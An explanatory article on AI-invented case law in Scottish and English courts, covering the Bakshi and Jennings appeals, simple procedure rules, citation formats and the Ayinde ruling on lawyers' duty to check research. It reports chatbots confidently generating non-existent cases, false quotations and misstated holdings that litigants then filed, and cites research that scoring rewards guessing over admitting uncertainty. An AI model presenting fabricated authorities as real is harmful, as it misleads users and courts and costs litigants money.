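# The Bakshi appeal and AI-invented case law in Scottish courts

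## Small claims, self-represented litigants and invented case law

People in Scotland can go to court without a lawyer to recover a small debt or dispute a bill, and some now write their legal arguments with a chatbot. Chatbots run on language models, which generate text by predicting likely next words, and their output sometimes includes court cases that never took place. Both lawyers and lay people have cited such cases before British judges. In July 2026 Sheriff Principal Nigel Ross refused an appeal by Susan Bakshi, who had no lawyer and whose submissions cited two cases that appeared not to exist, as Scottish Legal News reported in *Sheriff warns against AI-generated arguments after fake cases cited*. A false citation is a reference to a case that does not exist, or to a real judgment or statute that does not support what the writer claims for it, whether the mistake came from software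 or a person.

### From claim form to appeal

Sheriffs are the judges of Scotland's local courts. Under the Courts Reform (Scotland) Act 2014, Scotland is divided into sheriffdoms, currently six, each with a senior judge called the sheriff principal. Claims for £5,000 or less go through simple procedure, and larger claims go through the more formal "ordinary cause" process.

The Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service's *Guide to Simple Procedure* describes a process with few steps. The claimant fills in a form online, chooses one of 39 sheriff courts (usually the one where the other side lives or does business) and pays a fee. The other side, called the respondent, can dispute the claim, settle it, or admit it and ask for time to pay. A sheriff then decides any remaining dispute, with or without a hearing.

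Simple procedure is meant for people without lawyers. The review that led to it recommended a procedure "designed with unrepresented litigants in mind", as quoted in the Scottish Civil Justice Council's *Report on the consultation on the draft simple procedure rules*. The rules, in the Act of Sederunt (Simple Procedure) 2016, require the sheriff to be as informal as the dispute allows and to make sure that unrepresented parties are not unfairly disadvantaged. The sheriff may also throw out, at any time, a claim that obviously has no real prospect of success.

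Under section 82 of the Courts Reform (Scotland) Act 2014, a party to a simple procedure case may appeal only on a point of law, and only against the sheriff's final judgment. The sheriff's other decisions in the case cannot be reviewed. For example, a flat owner who refuses to pay a share of a roof repair could appeal on whether a statute required the payment, because that is a question of law. Whether the roofer did the work is a question of fact, so the sheriff's finding on it will normally stand.

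The appeal goes to the Sheriff Appeal Court. Every sheriff principal is also a judge of that court, and one judge may hear an appeal alone. The person who appeals is the appellant and the opponent is the respondent, regardless of who brought the original claim. If the appeal raises a complex or novel point of law and a party applies, section 112 of the 2014 Act allows the court to send it to the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court.

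Before the sheriff, an honest account of events and a folder of invoices may be enough for someone without a lawyer. They are little use on appeal, because section 82 allows argument only about the law. A program that writes fluent legal prose presumably looks most attractive at that stage.

A Scottish court can order one side to pay the other's legal costs, called expenses. The Sheriff Court Simple Procedure (Limits on Award of Expenses) Order 2016 limits these in small claims. A sheriff cannot award any expenses where the claim is worth £300 or less. The ceiling is £150 for claims above £300 and up to £1,500, and a tenth of the claim's value for those above £1,500 and up to £3,000. The order sets no ceiling for claims between £3,000 and £5,000, and its limits do not apply to some kinds of case, such as defamation.

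Under Part 3 of the 2014 Act, however, these limits do not apply to an appeal to the Sheriff Appeal Court. A person who loses a dispute over £1,000 therefore risks £150 in expenses, but has no limit on their liability for the expenses of an unsuccessful appeal. The limits also do not apply where a party has behaved in a "manifestly unreasonable" manner. Filing invented cases might well count, though the section does not mention it.

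### What allowance a party litigant gets

Scots law calls a person who conducts their own case a party litigant, known in England as a litigant in person. How lenient courts should be with party litigants has been disputed for years. In *All litigants are equal... but some more so?*, the solicitor Alastair Johnston (2019) writes that judges were once openly impatient with party litigants who broke the rules, then became so forgiving that represented opponents felt unfairly treated, and from 2018 began to be stricter again.

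The turning point in Johnston's account is *Barton v Wright Hassall*, an English case that reached the UK Supreme Court. Barton had sent a claim form by a method the rules did not allow, and by then the time limit for suing had passed. Lord Sumption accepted that a judge may make allowances for a lack of representation when managing a case or running a hearing, but said it would not usually justify "a lower standard of compliance with rules or orders of the court". Scottish judges took this up quickly. In *AW, Applicant* (2018) the Court of Session refused a man permission to appeal after he had lost by default for failing, despite several chances, to lodge documents on time. In *Garrow v Shaheen* (2019) the Sheriff Appeal Court refused to postpone a hearing so that a party litigant could lodge missing papers, but it also declined to give the other side a win by default.

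A judge also may not act as legal adviser to a litigant who has no lawyer. In a building dispute, the Court of Session held that a judge had gone too far by advising an appellant to amend the grounds of appeal, as Scottish Legal News reported in *Judge should not act as party litigant's legal adviser*.

These older rulings concern party litigants who missed deadlines or used the wrong form. They do not settle how far inexperience excuses a false citation, which is a different sort of fault because it can mislead the judge about the law.

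### Authorities and how to find them

An authority is a past judgment or a piece of legislation that a party cites in support of a legal argument. Some judgments bind later courts. Under section 48 of the 2014 Act, a decision of the Sheriff Appeal Court on the law binds every sheriff in Scotland, and also binds the Sheriff Appeal Court itself unless a larger number of its judges is sitting. Such decisions can arise from disputes over tiny sums. *Sheriff Appeal Court overrules earlier decision on judicial expenses*, a Scottish Legal News report, describes an appeal by a debt purchase company because its award of expenses was £87.75 short. The court held that an earlier ruling by a single appeal sheriff was wrong, so no one could safely rely on that ruling afterwards, even though it was a real case.

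A party who finds a binding authority on point has nearly won the legal argument, and even a non-binding one may persuade. A citation lets the judge and the opponent find the authority. Since 2005 the Court of Session has given each of its opinions a "neutral" citation, so called because it belongs to the court and not to any publisher. The Court of Session's *Form of Opinions and Neutral Citation* (2004) sets the pattern of year, court and number, with a paragraph number in square brackets where needed. Sheriff court judgments follow the same pattern. For example, the ninth paragraph of the note by Sheriff John MacRitchie (2026) in a claim for unpaid rent would be cited as *Your Home Partners v Kellichan and another* [2026] SC KDY 34 [9].

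| Piece | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Your Home Partners v Kellichan and another* | The parties, claimant first |
| [2026] | The year |
| SC | Sheriff court |
| KDY | Kirkcaldy, the town where the court sits |
| 34 | The number of the judgment |
| [9] | The paragraph |

The Bodleian Libraries give "1981 SLT 161" as an example of a citation to a printed law report. The letters stand for the *Scots Law Times* and the last number is the page.

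Much of this is convention that a reader could not deduce. The heading of the Kirkcaldy note also includes what looks like the court's own file number, KKD-SG738-25, so the town has two different abbreviations within a few lines.

To check a neutral citation, a reader can search for it on the court's website or in a case law database, then see whether a judgment comes up, the parties' names match and the cited paragraph supports the point. An empty search does not conclusively prove that a case is invented, because many decisions of lower courts and tribunals go unpublished. The paragraph cited above gives an example. MacRitchie could not find two tribunal decisions that the claimant relied on, and thought they might be unreported but somehow available to landlords. One had the reference FTS/HPC/CV/19/3145, with the initials of the Housing and Property Chamber in the right place and a plausible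 year. The court learned that no such case existed only when the sheriff clerk asked the tribunal. This check took up staff time, although the claimant had produced the reference with almost no effort.

### How a language model produces a case that does not exist

A hallucination is fluent output that states something untrue as fact. A chatbot working without a search tool does not look anything up when it answers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model until its probabilities match a vast collection of real text as closely as possible. The model then uses those probabilities to generate an answer one token at a time.

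Citations have a regular form, which models learn well in pretraining. A model trained on many judgments will readily output two surnames joined by a "v", a year in brackets, a court code and a number. But the form does not determine which number goes with which parties, and a wrong number looks as plausible as the right one.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between what models can learn from patterns and what they can't. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they can't work out a birthday they didn't learn in training. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible computer science title and a year, both wrong. Chatbots invent case law in much the same way.

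Their main result ties the writing of true statements to the easier task of recognising them. Take a mixture of half true and half false statements, and sort it by calling a statement true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Some share of the sorting will be wrong. The paper proves that

error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of false ones) − δ.

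The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies at that cut-off, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. The middle term is small whenever there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. If the model sorts some class of facts no better than a coin toss, it sorts half of them wrongly, and the formula then puts the error rate close to 100 per cent. The bound holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

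This problem is worst for rare facts. Kalai and colleagues show that, for facts without a pattern, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning draws on Alan Turing's idea that the number of things seen only once in a sample is a good guide to how many were never seen. The paper does not test legal citations, so applying the result to them requires a small inference. A famous case such as *Donoghue v Stevenson* appears in many textbooks, but a party to a small claim tends to need more obscure material, such as a sheriff's note on a rent dispute, which may appear in the training text once or never.

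A model could still output "I don't know", and developers do try to reduce confident falsehoods in a second stage of training called post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests instead reward guessing. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know" would. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only some. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will get models that guess when they are unsure.

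They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the same long-shot guess loses eight points on average. They also argue that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to the common view, because a program that answered from a fixed database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

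A party litigant's question often causes problems too. Someone who asks for a case showing that a landlord can sue in the sheriff court may be asking for a case that does not exist, and then the only correct reply is to say so.

### What a search tool changes

Many chatbots can now search the web, and some legal products search a case law database, so the model can copy citations from the text of real judgments. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination but say it does not eliminate it, because the same scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

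Search is also less effective against errors of content. A model may attach the wrong holding to a real case, present the losing side's argument as the court's decision, or rely on a judgment that a later court has overruled. It may also invent quotations from the source. In *Cork v Smith*, an English insolvency case of 2026, a junior solicitor at the firm Pinsent Masons used AI for research, and it generated false text that purported to be one of the Insolvency Rules, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026). The judge was concerned that statements in the firm's later letters to the court were misleading.

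Real cases that do not support the argument take more work to check than invented ones. Searching for the citation exposes most invented cases within a minute, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the argument, and even then a party litigant may not find it easy to tell.

### The duty to the court, and contempt

Lawyers owe a duty to the court as well as to their clients, and its main requirement is that they not mislead the judge. In England the High Court can enforce this duty directly. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, Dame Victoria Sharp describes the court's inherent power to regulate its own procedures and to hold lawyers to their duties to it. A party litigant has no professional licence to lose, and judges have only recently begun to explain what the duty requires of lay people.

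Contempt of court is more serious. It covers conduct by anyone that defies the court or obstructs the course of justice, and the penalty can be a fine or imprisonment. A false citation can obstruct justice if a court spends time on it or relies on it to decide a case. Whether it amounts to contempt depends heavily on what the person knew and how careless they were.

It is arguable whether the simple procedure rules prohibit citing an invented case by mistake. Parties must be honest with the sheriff. Representatives must also be honest, and must not "knowingly" make arguments that have no legal basis. A party litigant who copies an invented case from a chatbot and sincerely believes it is real has not lied and, on a literal reading, has broken neither rule. To find fault with that person, a court has to hold that they should have checked.

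## The Bakshi appeal and the sheriff principal's warning

In Susan Bakshi's appeal, Sheriff Principal Ross wrote that litigants are responsible for what they file, whoever or whatever produced it, and that false material can raise the question of a breach of duty even if the litigant was only careless. The details of the case come from a Scottish Legal News report of 14 July 2026, which quotes several passages of the judgment but doesn't give its date or citation.

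### A claim over insurance costs

James Gibb Management Ltd is a property management firm, usually called a factor in Scotland. Factors look after the shared parts of buildings and bill each owner for a share of the cost. Bakshi sought £4,995, arguing that it was unfair to make her contribute to certain insurance costs for properties she did not own. The claim failed, and the company was found not to have acted unlawfully. Bakshi appealed.

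Scottish Legal News does not describe the insurance or list the grounds of appeal. In one common arrangement, a single policy covers a whole building and every owner helps pay to insure the neighbours' flats. Whether an owner has to pay such a charge normally depends on the title deeds, the manager's terms and any relevant statute. An owner who finds the charge unfair has to show that it breaks one of these, and an earlier judgment in favour of an owner in the same position would be very useful. A chatbot asked to help with that argument might well supply such a judgment even if none exists.

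Ross called some of Bakshi's submissions "incoherent" and "irrelevant", and others "misleading" and "poorly focused". Little else is known about why the appeal failed. An appellant has to identify a mistake in the first decision, and Ross evidently concluded that Bakshi had not.

The case was probably a simple procedure claim, though Scottish Legal News does not confirm it. The sum is £5 below the limit for simple procedure, which claims of that size normally follow unless a sheriff transfers them to the ordinary cause. If so, Bakshi could appeal only on a point of law, and her 11 pages had to consist of legal argument, which few people without legal training can write well. She would also have had less help than at the first hearing. Sheriffs hearing disputed small claims must take an "interventionist and problem-solving approach" (Scottish Legal News, *New simple procedure does not change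 sheriff's powers*, a report on three test cases), but an appeal judge has no comparable duty to correct an appellant's legal argument.

The missing citation is harder to fill in. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's running list of confirmed and suspected incidents, includes the case among 13 new entries and names the Sheriff Appeal Court as one of the courts that decided them. A judgment that the court published in 2026 would be cited as [2026] SAC (Civ) followed by a number. The court's *Carolann Curran against Christopher Sinclair and Christina McIntosh* (2026), an appeal on which Ross also sat, is number 45 and dates from 7 July. A reader could guess from this that Bakshi's case is number 44 or 47, and the guess would look right even if it were wrong.

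### The wording of the warning

Ross regretted that 11 pages of argument had encouraged Bakshi to believe that her claim was sound. He called the pages "apparently software-generated" and found them misleading, unfocused and exaggerated. The person harmed in this passage is Bakshi herself, who lost the hearing and ended up owing money for it. Ross did not treat the argument's influence on her as an excuse.

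Ross then raised what he called "a more serious point", that two of the cited cases "appear to be non-existent". Judges can usually spot a bad argument by reading it, but they cannot tell from the document alone that a cited case does not exist. If nobody searches for the case, it may affect the decision.

The word "appear" is a sensible precaution, since a case that nobody can find may exist but be unpublished. Scottish Legal News does not name the two cases, nor does it report how Ross looked for them or whether anyone asked Bakshi for copies. Asking for copies would be a fair test, since a party who has read a judgment can normally produce it.

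Ross then stated the principle: "Every litigant must take responsibility for their own submissions." Litigants do not escape this, Ross added, by adopting material from "a third party, or a software programme". A person who lodges a document with the court adopts its contents as their own argument, regardless of who drafted it. The third party could be a friend, a paid adviser or the author of a website template.

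The rule therefore does not depend on whether AI was used. Ross could write "apparently software-generated" without investigating further, because Bakshi would have been just as responsible if a neighbour had written the 11 pages. This makes the rule considerably more practical than one aimed specifically at AI, which would require courts to establish how each document was written. They have no reliable way to do that when a litigant denies using a chatbot or does not mention it. Under Ross's rule, a court only has to check whether the cited case exists and supports the point.

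Ross presumably did not mean "every litigant" to include a client whose solicitor files an invented case, although the words literally cover such a client because the solicitor is also a third party who prepares material. When a lawyer is involved, courts look first to the lawyer. The English High Court had already set out lawyers' duty to check their research in *Ayinde*.

In the last and strongest sentence, Ross wrote that attempts to influence a judge with false material, "whether knowingly or carelessly presented", "must raise fundamental questions of breach of ...".

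An attempt can be careless because, on the most natural reading, the person must intend to persuade the judge but need not know that the material is false. Anyone who files a submission intends to influence the decision. The attempt is enough by itself, even if it fails. Otherwise, litigants would avoid blame whenever someone caught the false citation in time.

"False material" is broader than invented cases. It would naturally include a made-up quotation from a real judgment, or a real judgment cited for the opposite of what it decided. Checking that a case exists would not prevent these errors, and a party litigant could read a case in good faith and still misstate what it decided. It is difficult to say whether such a misunderstanding counts as careless, and the passages in Scottish Legal News do not resolve this.

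They do not define carelessness either. One possible standard would treat anyone who cites a case without looking it up as careless, whatever they believed about the software. A more lenient standard would consider what the person knew, so someone who had never heard of chatbots inventing cases might not be at fault. The stricter standard is easier to apply but harsher on people who trusted a product that gave them no reason for doubt. The difference between the standards will probably shrink with time, because each publicised case makes it less believable that a regular chatbot user has never heard of the problem.

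Either standard leaves room for honest mistakes. Someone might search for a citation, find a judgment with the right names and not notice that it concerns a different dispute between the same parties. That person would not have presented false material knowingly, and perhaps not carelessly either.

A reasonable objection is that this asks too much of party litigants, who may not know what a neutral citation is or where to search for one, and that simple procedure exists partly to spare them such things. The best reply is that they don't have to cite cases. A flat owner can set out the charge, the title deeds and why the charge seems wrong, and leave the case law to the judge. Someone who chooses to cite a case is asking the judge to rely on it, and if they don't check that it exists, that work falls on the opponent and the court, neither of whom chose to cite it.

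The phrase "duty to the court" usually describes what lawyers owe, but Ross used it in a case about someone with no lawyer, which implies that lay people owe some kind of duty too. He is not reported to have explained where a lay person's duty comes from, how far it matches a lawyer's, or what happens if someone breaches it.

Ross also did not find a breach. His phrase "must raise fundamental questions" means that a court should ask those questions, but nothing in the report indicates that he answered them in Bakshi's case.

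### What Ross found and what he inferred

Lee warns that a case's inclusion on the list does not establish that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly, and asks readers to distinguish judicial findings from admissions, allegations and possibilities. The Bakshi ruling contains some of each, and it is easy to misreport the possibilities as findings in a quick summary.

Ross found the submissions misleading, overstated and in places irrelevant, which he could judge from reading them without knowing where they came from. He inferred that software had been used, and signalled this with "apparently". The quoted passages refer only to "software", while Scottish Legal News uses the term "AI-generated" in its headline and its own summary. This is very likely right, since few other kinds of software write 11 pages of legal argument, but the report names no tool and mentions no admission by Bakshi.

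The evidence for the inference is good but not conclusive. General, overstated prose is weak evidence, because people wrote that way about their own lawsuits long before chatbots existed. The two missing cases are stronger evidence, because a person working unaided is unlikely to make up case names and citations, while a language model does so readily. But they do not show that Bakshi used a language model herself. She could have copied the passages from a website or got them from someone who did not say how they were produced.

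It is also unclear whether Bakshi acted knowingly or carelessly. Ross named both possibilities in a general statement but, as far as Scottish Legal News reports, did not say which applied to her. Nothing in the report suggests that she knew the cases were false, and the remark that the argument had encouraged her to believe in her claim suggests that she trusted the argument.

The only orders reported are the refusal of the appeal and an award of expenses. The report mentions no finding of contempt, fine, or order requiring Bakshi to explain where the cases came from. Contempt would have required a separate inquiry into her state of mind, of the kind Sheriff MacRitchie had considered a few months earlier in the Kirkcaldy rent case.

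### The NatWest appeal eight months earlier

Ross had already dealt with a similar problem in *Mark Jennings against NatWest Group plc* [2025] SAC (Civ) 41, which he decided alone in the Sheriff Appeal Court on 21 November 2025. In that case, the full judgment shows exactly what part the false citations played.

Mark Jennings used a NatWest branch in Herne Bay, Kent, and asked for material promoting Pride to be removed from it. When the bank refused, he sued NatWest Group plc under the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination. He brought the case in Edinburgh, where the company has its legal home, and sought £35,000 and an order to remove the material. The sheriff dismissed the action after a debate, which in Scottish procedure is a hearing on the law before anyone gives evidence. At a debate, the sheriff considers whether the claimant would be entitled to a remedy if every alleged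 fact were true. The legal term for a claim that fails this test is "irrelevant".

A major difficulty was that Jennings had sued the parent company, but a different company in the group ran the branch. On appeal he asked to rewrite his case to rely on sections 111 and 112 of the Act. These apply to someone who instructs, causes or induces another person to break the Act, or knowingly helps them do so.

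Ross held that the new version would fail too. The rewritten complaint concerned the layout of one branch, where customers supposedly could not avoid the display as they queued, but Jennings attributed the breach to a nationwide policy. He did not explain how a head office in Edinburgh would know about or control the position of signs in a branch in Kent. The case also had smaller mismatches, such as allegations suggesting that moving the material temporarily would be enough, when the order he sought would have prohibited the material.

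Jennings also lodged the request late, on 29 September 2025. The appeal had begun on 23 July and both sides had since filed written submissions, so the bank had to answer two different cases. Ross accepted that courts make "some allowance for unrepresented litigants", but cited *Barton v Wright Hassall* on the need to balance both parties' rights. He refused the changes, and the original claim then failed for the reasons the sheriff had given.

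Only one of the judgment's 26 paragraphs deals with AI. In it Ross wrote that Jennings's submissions "require caution" because Jennings had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His source for this was a supplementary submission by Jennings himself. Ross thought the use of ChatGPT might explain why the submissions consisted largely of "free-form legal propositions with only limited link to the facts". At least three of the cited cases appeared not to exist.

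In the same paragraph Ross mistakenly described ChatGPT as "an artificial-intelligence database", an error many users probably share. A legal database returns only cases that have been entered into it, whereas a chatbot can generate citations to cases that don't exist. A litigant who thinks of a chatbot as a database has little reason to check its cases elsewhere.

The judgment contains no warning like the one in Bakshi's case. Ross did not mention a duty to the court, carelessness or responsibility for the output of software. He called for caution only in his own reading of the submissions, and after noting the missing cases he went straight on to the grounds of appeal.

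Ross used sterner language in Bakshi's case than in Jennings's, although the facts of the earlier case seem worse. Jennings had cited at least three apparently invented cases to Bakshi's two, and he had certainly used a chatbot. Ross may have been milder with Jennings because he was open about using ChatGPT, since Scottish Legal News reports no similar disclosure by Bakshi. Ross may also have grown less patient after seeing the same thing again. The Kirkcaldy ruling, in which another Scottish judge treated invented authorities as a possible contempt, also came between the two appeals. Ross is not reported to have given a reason, and two cases are too few to establish a trend in one judge's thinking.

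### Effect on the result and on expenses

The false citations did not decide Jennings's appeal. Ross gave his reasons over 13 paragraphs without returning to the missing cases, and the claim would have failed in the same way if Jennings had cited nothing. But Ross wrote that the ChatGPT material had "served to complicate and obscure the true analysis of the issues", which means he and the bank's lawyers had to work through it to reach the real dispute.

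The same is probably true of Bakshi's appeal, but the evidence is thinner. Scottish Legal News presents the two missing cases as an additional and more serious concern, not as the reason she lost. Removing an invented case doesn't weaken an argument, because the case never supported it. The citations might still have hurt her if they made Ross trust the rest of her submissions less. That risk is smaller for a legal argument than for a witness's account of events, because a judge can check legal propositions independently.

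The award of expenses does not look like a penalty either. Ross said in the NatWest case that the successful party is normally entitled to expenses, and he ordered Jennings to pay the expenses of the appeal on that basis. Scottish Legal News reported that Bakshi had to pay "the expenses of the appeal hearing", which could be a narrower order, limited to the hearing, or just a looser description of the usual one. Scottish courts can show disapproval of a party's conduct by awarding expenses on a more generous scale, but the Scottish Legal News report does not mention that Ross did so.

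Even without a penalty, false citations may add to the losing side's bill. If the winning side's lawyer spends an hour searching for cases that do not exist, the client can try to recover the cost of that hour from the loser. The amount of expenses in Bakshi's case is not public, and the limits on expenses in small claims would not have helped her on appeal.

Invented authorities affected the proceedings more directly in the Kirkcaldy rent case. The law firm Morton Fraser MacRoberts (2026) explains that they led the sheriff to assign an otherwise unnecessary hearing. No one has reported a wasted hearing in Bakshi's case, which may be one reason why Ross only gave a warning.

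### How far the warning binds other judges

The Sheriff Appeal Court's decisions on the law bind every sheriff in Scotland, but only the reasoning needed to reach the result is binding. Lawyers call other remarks obiter, from the Latin for "by the way", and later judges may follow them but don't have to.

Ross's warning looks obiter. The appeal seems to have failed because the argument was bad, and it would also have failed if all the cited cases had been real but irrelevant. Ross did not need to decide what duty a party litigant owes to the court, and apparently did not. A sheriff who later faces an invented case can quote him with approval but is probably free to disagree.

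A single judge's ruling can be binding and still be overruled soon afterwards. In *Cabot Financial (UK) Limited against Jordan Walls* (2025), the dispute over £87.75, Ross was one of three Sheriff Appeal Court judges who overruled a single appeal sheriff.

The warning may matter more in practice than its formal status suggests. A sheriff principal is a senior judge, and sheriffs know that an appeal from their decisions may come before him. Parties will probably use his words first in arguments about expenses. The limits on expenses in small claims do not protect a party who has acted unreasonably. A landlord or factor whose opponent has cited an invented case can now argue that the opponent did so, relying on the sheriff principal's warning, which connected even careless false citations with breach of duty. A sheriff who accepted that argument could award more than the usual maximum.

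The part of the warning about responsibility for one's own submissions is the least open to challenge. It applies the ordinary rule that people answer for the documents they lodge to documents produced with AI. A judge who rejected it would have to explain why software should excuse a litigant when a friend's bad advice does not. The sentence about carelessness and duty goes further, and another court could more easily narrow it, for example by holding that a lay person breaches the duty only by ignoring a warning or an obvious sign that something is wrong.

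Few of the people Ross was addressing are likely to have read his warning. Scottish Legal News describes its newsletter subscribers as "more than 17,100 legal professionals".

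## The Ayinde ruling and the duty of lawyers to check AI research

A year before Ross warned Bakshi, two English judges set out what lawyers must do when they use AI for legal research. Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson ruled in the High Court on 6 June 2025 in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* [2025] EWHC 1383 (Admin), which also covers an unrelated claim, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In both cases, lawyers had put invented authorities before a judge. The hearing concerned the lawyers' conduct, not their clients' disputes. Lawyers call this a "Hamid" hearing, after a 2012 case.

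### Five invented cases in a housing claim

Haringey council in London had decided that Frederick Ayinde did not have a priority need for housing. He challenged the council's failure to house him while it reviewed that decision. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, ran the case, and Sarah Forey, a barrister in the supervised final stage of training, wrote the grounds of claim.

Forey cited five cases that do not exist. One was *El Gendi v Camden*, in which the High Court had supposedly criticised a council for the same failure. The citation she gave belongs to a dispute over a charity's business rates. The grounds also described a duty to house anyone who asks for a review, whereas section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 says only that a council "may" do so.

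The council's solicitor could not find the cases and told the law centre on 4 February 2025. The law centre asked Forey for copies several times but never got any. She did draft a reply to the council, in which she described the mistakes as "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them. The law centre changed "I" to "we" and "me" to "we" and sent the reply on 5 March. The council then applied for a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay costs caused by their own misconduct.

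At the hearing in April, Forey told Mr Justice Ritchie that she kept a box of copied cases and a list summarising them, and had "dragged and dropped" *El Gendi* from the list. Ritchie pointed out that she could not have photocopied a case that did not exist. He found that she had cited the cases "not caring whether they existed or not", but he could not tell whether she had used AI. He ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and referred the matter to their regulators.

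Her account had changed by the time of the Hamid hearing. She now said that all her research was electronic and that she did not think she had mentioned photocopies in a box. She had deleted the list because a senior colleague advised her to. She denied using AI tools, but said she might have searched Google and taken in AI-generated summaries without realising what they were. She also disclosed that she had cited non-existent cases in a second claim.

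Her defence was that the legal principles were sound and real cases supported them, so her citations were like a tin with the wrong label but the right product inside. The judges replied that this "entirely misses the point". The analogy was also poor, since Forey conceded that the real case she had since found concerned a different subsection. A judge reads a cited case to find out whether the principle is sound, and an invented citation makes that impossible. The same argument came up in a 2026 Mississippi case described in *Battle of the AIs* (MFMac, 2026), where lawyers on both sides had cited invented cases. The judge would not accept being right about the law as a reason to reduce the penalties. On this reasoning, a reduction would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of their conclusion.

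Sharp and Johnson saw two possible explanations. Either Forey had deliberately included fake cases, or she had used AI and then lied about it in a witness statement. Each would be contempt, so they held that the case met the threshold for contempt proceedings. They gave little weight to the possibility that she had copied an AI summary from a search page without knowing it was AI, because she had produced no evidence of that. Such a mistake is realistic, however. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an invented case in the High Court, and understood that it came from an AI response to an internet search, according to an extract on an Irish blog (guestposter (2026), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*).

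The judges nevertheless chose not to start contempt proceedings against Forey, because the facts were too contested for a summary process, which also could not examine the people who had trained and supervised her. She was also very junior, and had already faced public criticism and a referral. The judges referred her to the Bar Standards Board, the barristers' regulator, and warned that their leniency was "not a precedent". They also referred the law centre's solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), because he had done too little after the council's clear warning. They cleared the paralegal, who had followed instructions throughout.

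### A solicitor who relied on his client's research

Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. In a side dispute over the deadline for the defendants' evidence, he and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, each filed a witness statement full of case law. Mrs Justice Dias had a judicial assistant check their 45 citations. Eighteen of the cases did not exist, including one attributed to Dias herself. Many of the others did not contain the words quoted from them or had nothing to do with the application.

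Al-Haroun admitted doing the research with public AI tools, search engines and other online sources, and trusting the results. Hussain admitted relying on his client's work without checking it. The judges called it "extraordinary" that a lawyer should depend on a client for legal research.

The judges accepted that Hussain had not known the citations were false, partly because nobody trying to deceive Dias would cite a fake decision attributed to that same judge. The case therefore did not meet the threshold for contempt, but they referred him and his firm to the SRA. They did not refer a barrister who had seen the material but advised against making the application. They accepted Al-Haroun's apology and took no action against him.

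Hussain's side cited more than three times as many invented cases as Forey, in a far larger claim, but he fared better at the hearing. He had promptly given a believable explanation, while hers kept changing.

### What the lawyer has to check

The High Court called AI a useful tool in litigation, but held that lawyers who use it for legal research have "a professional duty" to check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. The judges named the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers as such sources. The government and National Archives databases are free, so the cost of a subscription is a weak excuse for not checking. The judges treated Forey's possible lack of access to paid services as marginal mitigation at best.

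The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The judges compared this to relying on a trainee or an internet search, where lawyers have always been responsible for the work they use. The June 2025 ruling describes free chatbots as incapable of reliable legal research, which may not be true of the best current tools. But the comparison still holds as tools improve, because a lawyer has to check a good trainee's work too. Better tools have not ended the problem so far. Lee expected that they would have done by now, and wrote in October 2026 that he had been wrong.

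Careful prompting does not replace the check. A tax tribunal had earlier suggested ways for litigants to reduce the danger, including asking a chatbot not to answer when unsure and to point out the weaknesses in their case. Both requests rely on the chatbot to judge its own reliability, and Sharp and Johnson doubted that either would help much.

The ruling also extends beyond the lawyers who do the research. Heads of barristers' chambers, managing partners of law firms and regulators must take "practical and effective measures" to make lawyers comply, and the court said it would ask about those measures in future Hamid hearings. It had found plenty of published guidance, including a Bar Council document from January 2024, and concluded that guidance alone was not working.

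The Bar Council updated its AI guidance in November 2025, according to Law360's *Bar Council Flags AI Pitfalls After High Court Rebuke* (2025), and the Bar Standards Board has since issued its own. A change to the judicial review claim form looks more useful. Lawyers must now sign a statement of truth that the authorities they cite exist, as the Law Society of Ireland reported in *Solicitors under probe after false citations*. A lawyer who signs without checking can no longer blame the error only on an oversight in the research.

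### From public criticism to prison

The High Court listed the powers a court can use against a lawyer who breaches these duties. Most have their own test.

| Sanction | When a court may use it |
|---|---|
| Public admonishment | Enough by itself only in exceptional circumstances |
| Wasted costs order | The lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, this caused a party unnecessary costs, and the order is just |
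| Referral to a regulator | Likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court |
| Contempt proceedings | The lawyer may have known that the material was false, or lacked an honest belief that it was true, and the court considers proceedings worthwhile |
| Referral to the police | The court has reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime |

The list also includes ordinary costs orders and striking out a case, but the ruling gives no separate test for either. A few weeks earlier, in *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority*, the judge struck out a former solicitor's grounds of appeal as an abuse of process. He was appealing against the loss of his right to practise and had cited 25 cases that did not exist, which he never withdrew, even after the SRA pointed them out. He blamed an ordinary Google search that he had not "double-verified", and had to pay costs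 on a more generous scale than usual, writes D'Avola in *The Curious Case of the Cases That Were Not*.

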